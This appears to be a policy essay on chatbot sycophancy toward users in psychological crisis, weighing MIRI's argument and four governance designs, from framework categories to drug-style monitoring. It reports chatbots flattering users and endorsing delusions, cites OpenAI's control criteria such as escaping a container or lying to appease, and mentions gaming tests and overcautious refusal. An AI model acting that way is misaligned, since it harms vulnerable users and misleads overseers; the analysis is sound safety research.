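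The argument begins with a gap between a model's answers and its behaviour. If asked, ChatGPT will say that it is dangerous to tell a person on the edge of psychosis that he is a genius with a secret mission, and will explain why. Yet it may tell such a person exactly that in a long conversation. MIRI cites Allan Brooks, who escaped his delusion partly by asking a second chatbot about it. That chatbot immediately identified the first one's claims as baseless, but it also failed when journalists tested it in a similar conversation.

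MIRI compares the chatbot to a man called John, who agrees that flattery can make psychosis worse and then flatters his vulnerable friends anyway. It would be foolish to give John a lot of power, even if most of his conversations were pleasant and his friends might have become ill without him. The argument depends on what the model did, whether or not anyone became ill as a result, so it does not require an estimate of excess cases.

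The comparison with John may make the chatbot seem more like a person than it is. John carries his beliefs from one conversation to the next. A model's correct answer about psychosis and its bad reply to a psychotic user may come from different patterns in its training, and it may fail to recognise that the user has the condition it described correctly. In that case the problem is partly a lack of skill. But the model would not be much safer to trust, because its answers about how it should behave would still be a poor guide to its behaviour.

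MIRI also argues that the problem persisted after OpenAI tried to fix it. People were still getting sycophantic replies in the summer of 2025, months after the company had instructed the model to avoid flattery. GPT-5 then reduced the share of sycophantic replies from 14.5% to under 6% in OpenAI's own tests.

Later events are harder to interpret. Newer models have generally done better on delusions, as MIRI expected. It predicted that companies would suppress the visible symptoms and that other strange behaviour would appear elsewhere. This prediction may turn out to be right, but it means MIRI can count a failed fix as evidence for its theory without counting a successful fix as evidence against it.

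A fairer test would examine the model's behavior outside the situations a company trained it for. Researchers could train a model to stop endorsing delusions and then see whether it also became more honest about foolish investments, bad poetry or an engineer's unsafe design. If it did, the training would have changed something general about the model. If it improved only on delusions, that would support MIRI's view that companies are treating symptoms.

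A less alarming explanation is that OpenAI rewarded replies that users liked and got a model that pleased users. That is an ordinary product design mistake, which the company could have predicted. MIRI would reply that this is a simple form of the same problem, because the company wanted a helpful model and trained one that sought approval. Both accounts support testing for sycophancy, but only MIRI's suggests that a model's flattery could be an early sign of a loss of control.

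OpenAI's framework already has a place for evidence of sycophancy. When OpenAI describes how it might show that a powerful model follows instructions safely, it gives examples of behaviour that would count against the model. These include "trying to escape a container", a classic sign of a dangerous AI system, and "lying to the user to appease them", a form of sycophancy. OpenAI could therefore include sycophancy results in its case that a model is under control without first deciding whether psychosis is a catastrophe.

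### Four possible designs

*Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) suggests that companies' frameworks could be revised, supplemented with new ones, or made part of regulation. For psychological injury, there are at least four designs. OpenAI could revise its existing framework by adding psychological injury as a Tracked Category or a Research Category. It could also add a separate release gate, or a monitoring system modelled on drug safety, alongside that framework. A government could make either the gate or the monitoring system compulsory.

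| Design | What triggers action | Who decides | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracked Category | Test results suggest that a model has reached a danger threshold | OpenAI's leadership, with advice from its committee | Nobody knows what score corresponds to thousands of injuries |
| Research Category | Nothing automatic; the committee reviews the research periodically | OpenAI's leadership, with advice from its committee | Research continues for years without affecting a release |
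| Separate release gate | A new version fails a fixed limit, or does clearly worse than an earlier one | The company, unless a law gives an outside body a veto | Companies train models to pass the test, or make them too cautious |
| Post-release monitoring | Injuries rise above the expected number, or reports cluster after an update | An outside body, if it has the data and the power to order changes | It finds the harm only after people have been hurt |

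### What would a Tracked Category look like?

A Tracked Category needs a High threshold. One modelled on OpenAI's wording for biological weapons might read:

> The model endorses delusions, encourages self-harm or discourages users from seeking help often enough to cause at least 2,000 deaths or psychotic episodes a year that would not have happened with the tools available in 2021. One indication of this is that it does at least one of these things in more than 5% of a fixed set of long test conversations with simulated users in crisis.

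The wording sounds precise, but nobody can calculate the 5%. The number of injuries in a year would be approximately

V × f × p

where V is the number of vulnerable people who talk to the chatbot that year, f is the share of them with whom it fails badly, and p is the chance that such a failure causes a grave injury that would not otherwise have happened.

V is very uncertain. At the weekly rate OpenAI reported for psychosis and mania, a billion users would include between 700,000 and 36 million vulnerable people over a year, depending on how many show signs in more than one week. Nobody has measured p, so the table uses two invented values to show how often the chatbot would have to fail to cause 2,000 injuries.

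| Vulnerable users in a year | If 0.1% of failures cause a grave injury | If 1% of failures cause a grave injury |
|---|---|---|
| 700,000 | Impossible, because even failing with everyone would cause only 700 injuries | 29% |
| 36 million | 5.5% | 0.5% |

The right limit could be 0.5%, 29% or no limit. The 5% in the sample threshold is about right in one of the four cases and badly wrong in the others. These calculations also assume that a model fails as often with real users as it does in the test, which is unlikely when testers choose difficult conversations. Kasirzadeh similarly complains that existing frameworks lack a rigorous justification for their figures for deaths and damage. A company can also exploit such uncertainty by choosing a limit that its model already meets.

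The threshold could keep a worse model in use. On OpenAI's mental health test, the October 2025 version of GPT-5 failed more than 7% of the time, above the 5% limit. A strict rule would have blocked it and left users with the August version, which failed 73% of the time. The rule would need an exception for updates that replace a more dangerous model.

Another problem is that OpenAI tests for dangerous capabilities with a version of the model that almost never refuses. This makes sense for biology, because a model without the relevant knowledge cannot provide it even if it never refuses. But almost any language model can write a speech telling a man that he is a prophet. Almost every model would therefore reach the High level in such a test, and the result would not distinguish a chatbot that normally refuses to write such a speech from one that doesn't.

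OpenAI could accept this and treat every chatbot as permanently High. It would then have to show that its safeguards made the finished product safe enough to release. That rule is workable, but it would amount to a release gate inside the framework, and the capability test would serve no purpose.

The Critical level would make even less sense, because it also requires protection during development, when no customer can use a sycophantic model and it endangers very few people.

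### Would a Research Category be enough?

A Research Category fits the current evidence much better. OpenAI would have to keep improving its tests and submit the findings to the Safety Advisory Group, but it would not have to state how many injuries a given score represents, which it does not yet know.

OpenAI sets no deadline for turning a Research Category into a Tracked Category or dropping it, so the company could study emotional reliance indefinitely while releasing models that made it worse. The category would be more useful if OpenAI named a result that would change its rules. For example, it could promise to set a release limit if researchers found in patients' chat logs that a certain kind of reply often came before a relapse.

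OpenAI already does much of this research outside the framework. It released MentalHealthBench as an open benchmark, partly because earlier tests concentrated on emergencies and did not assess other conversations well. A Research Category would therefore mainly add regular review by the committee that advises on releases.

### How would a separate gate work?

A separate rule could require a company to test any change in a chatbot's behaviour before release, even if the model had not become more capable. This rule would have covered the April 2025 update. The company would run a fixed set of conversations on the old and new versions and hold back the new one if it did clearly worse. It could also set a maximum failure rate, with an exception for updates that are safer than the version they replace.

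"Clearly worse" needs a definition because test scores vary by chance. Suppose the old version fails 10% of the time and the company tests each version on 1,000 separate conversations. The difference would have to be about 2.6 percentage points to make chance an unlikely explanation by the usual 5% standard, so the test would usually miss a real rise from 10% to 12%. With 10,000 conversations per version, the threshold would fall to about 0.8 points.

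More tests also mean more false alarms. With three independent tests and a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, about one harmless update in seven would fail at least one. The company could repeat a failed test with new conversations before deciding. It should also compare each model with the best earlier version, so that a series of small declines cannot add up unnoticed.

Even a well-designed gate would affect how companies train their models. If endorsing a delusion counts as a failure and abandoning the user does not, a company can pass by making the chatbot refuse more often. Clinicians would have to penalise both mistakes. They would also need to keep some of the test conversations secret, or companies could train their models on them.

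A company that runs its own release gate can waive a result it dislikes, but giving the gate to a regulator could make every small update wait for approval, including one that fixes a dangerous fault. A compromise would let the company release an urgent fix immediately but require it to publish the failed result and explain its decision. This would be weaker than a veto but more informative than the present system, in which OpenAI publishes scores without saying which score would be too low.

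Lawmakers could also rely on existing rules. The Centre for Future Generations recommends that Europe enforce its AI, digital services and consumer laws together, with the protection of people's thinking as a common standard. It says vulnerability varies among all users and builds up with exposure. This view suits chatbot injuries better than a rule that protects only children or people with a diagnosis, because many people who become ill had no diagnosis. But it is harder to turn into a pass-or-fail test, because a conversation that is safe on the first night could be harmful on the fiftieth.

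### Monitoring chatbots like medicines

Drug regulators do not expect trials to find every rare side effect. Doctors report suspected cases after a drug goes on sale, researchers compare patients' medical records, and the regulator can require a warning or withdraw the drug. A similar system for chatbots could build on Morrin's proposed database of conversations and health records, add reports from families, and let an outside body compare different versions of a model.

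Of the four designs, only this one would measure injuries directly. It could also detect harms nobody had thought to test for. OpenAI already prefers monitoring for many manipulation risks, though it would do the monitoring itself.

The obvious drawback is delay. If a new version raised the rate of psychosis by 50% among 900 million users, it would cause about 10,000 additional cases a month. A system that took four months to detect the increase would do so only after about 40,000 additional cases. Some models are not in use for much longer than that. OpenAI decides at least every six months whether to update its safety reports on its most capable models, but it removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT after four months.

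A gradual release would greatly reduce the damage. Detecting a 50% increase takes about 300,000 person-years in each group, by the formula used earlier for excess cases. A company could give the new version to 3.6 million consenting users for a month while another 3.6 million kept the old one. About 40 people would be injured before the study had enough data, instead of 10,000 in a month of full release.

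No company is close to being able to do this. It would need medical records for 7.2 million people, and a month may be too short for someone to develop a psychotic illness and see a doctor. Detecting a 10% increase would require about 74 million people in each group for the month. Volunteers might also be healthier than other users, or less private about their problems. An ethics committee would have to decide whether researchers could test a version they suspected was harmful, although companies already compare new and old versions on their users without measuring psychiatric illness.

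Outside access to a company's data matters because the company has little reason to publicise a rise in illness among its users. Even without that data, independent testers can find faults that the company missed or tolerated. Common Sense Media, a child safety group, tested ChatGPT for Teens and called it an unacceptable risk after it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). But testers see only their own conversations, so they cannot tell how many real teenagers had similar ones, or what happened to them afterwards.

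To find that out, researchers would need conversation logs, a record of when each version was released, and the error rates of the company's detectors. They would also need permission to publish results the company disliked. Logs of people in crisis are among the most sensitive records a company holds, so researchers should probably analyse them on a secure system and take away only totals. A leak would hurt those people, and others might stop asking for help.
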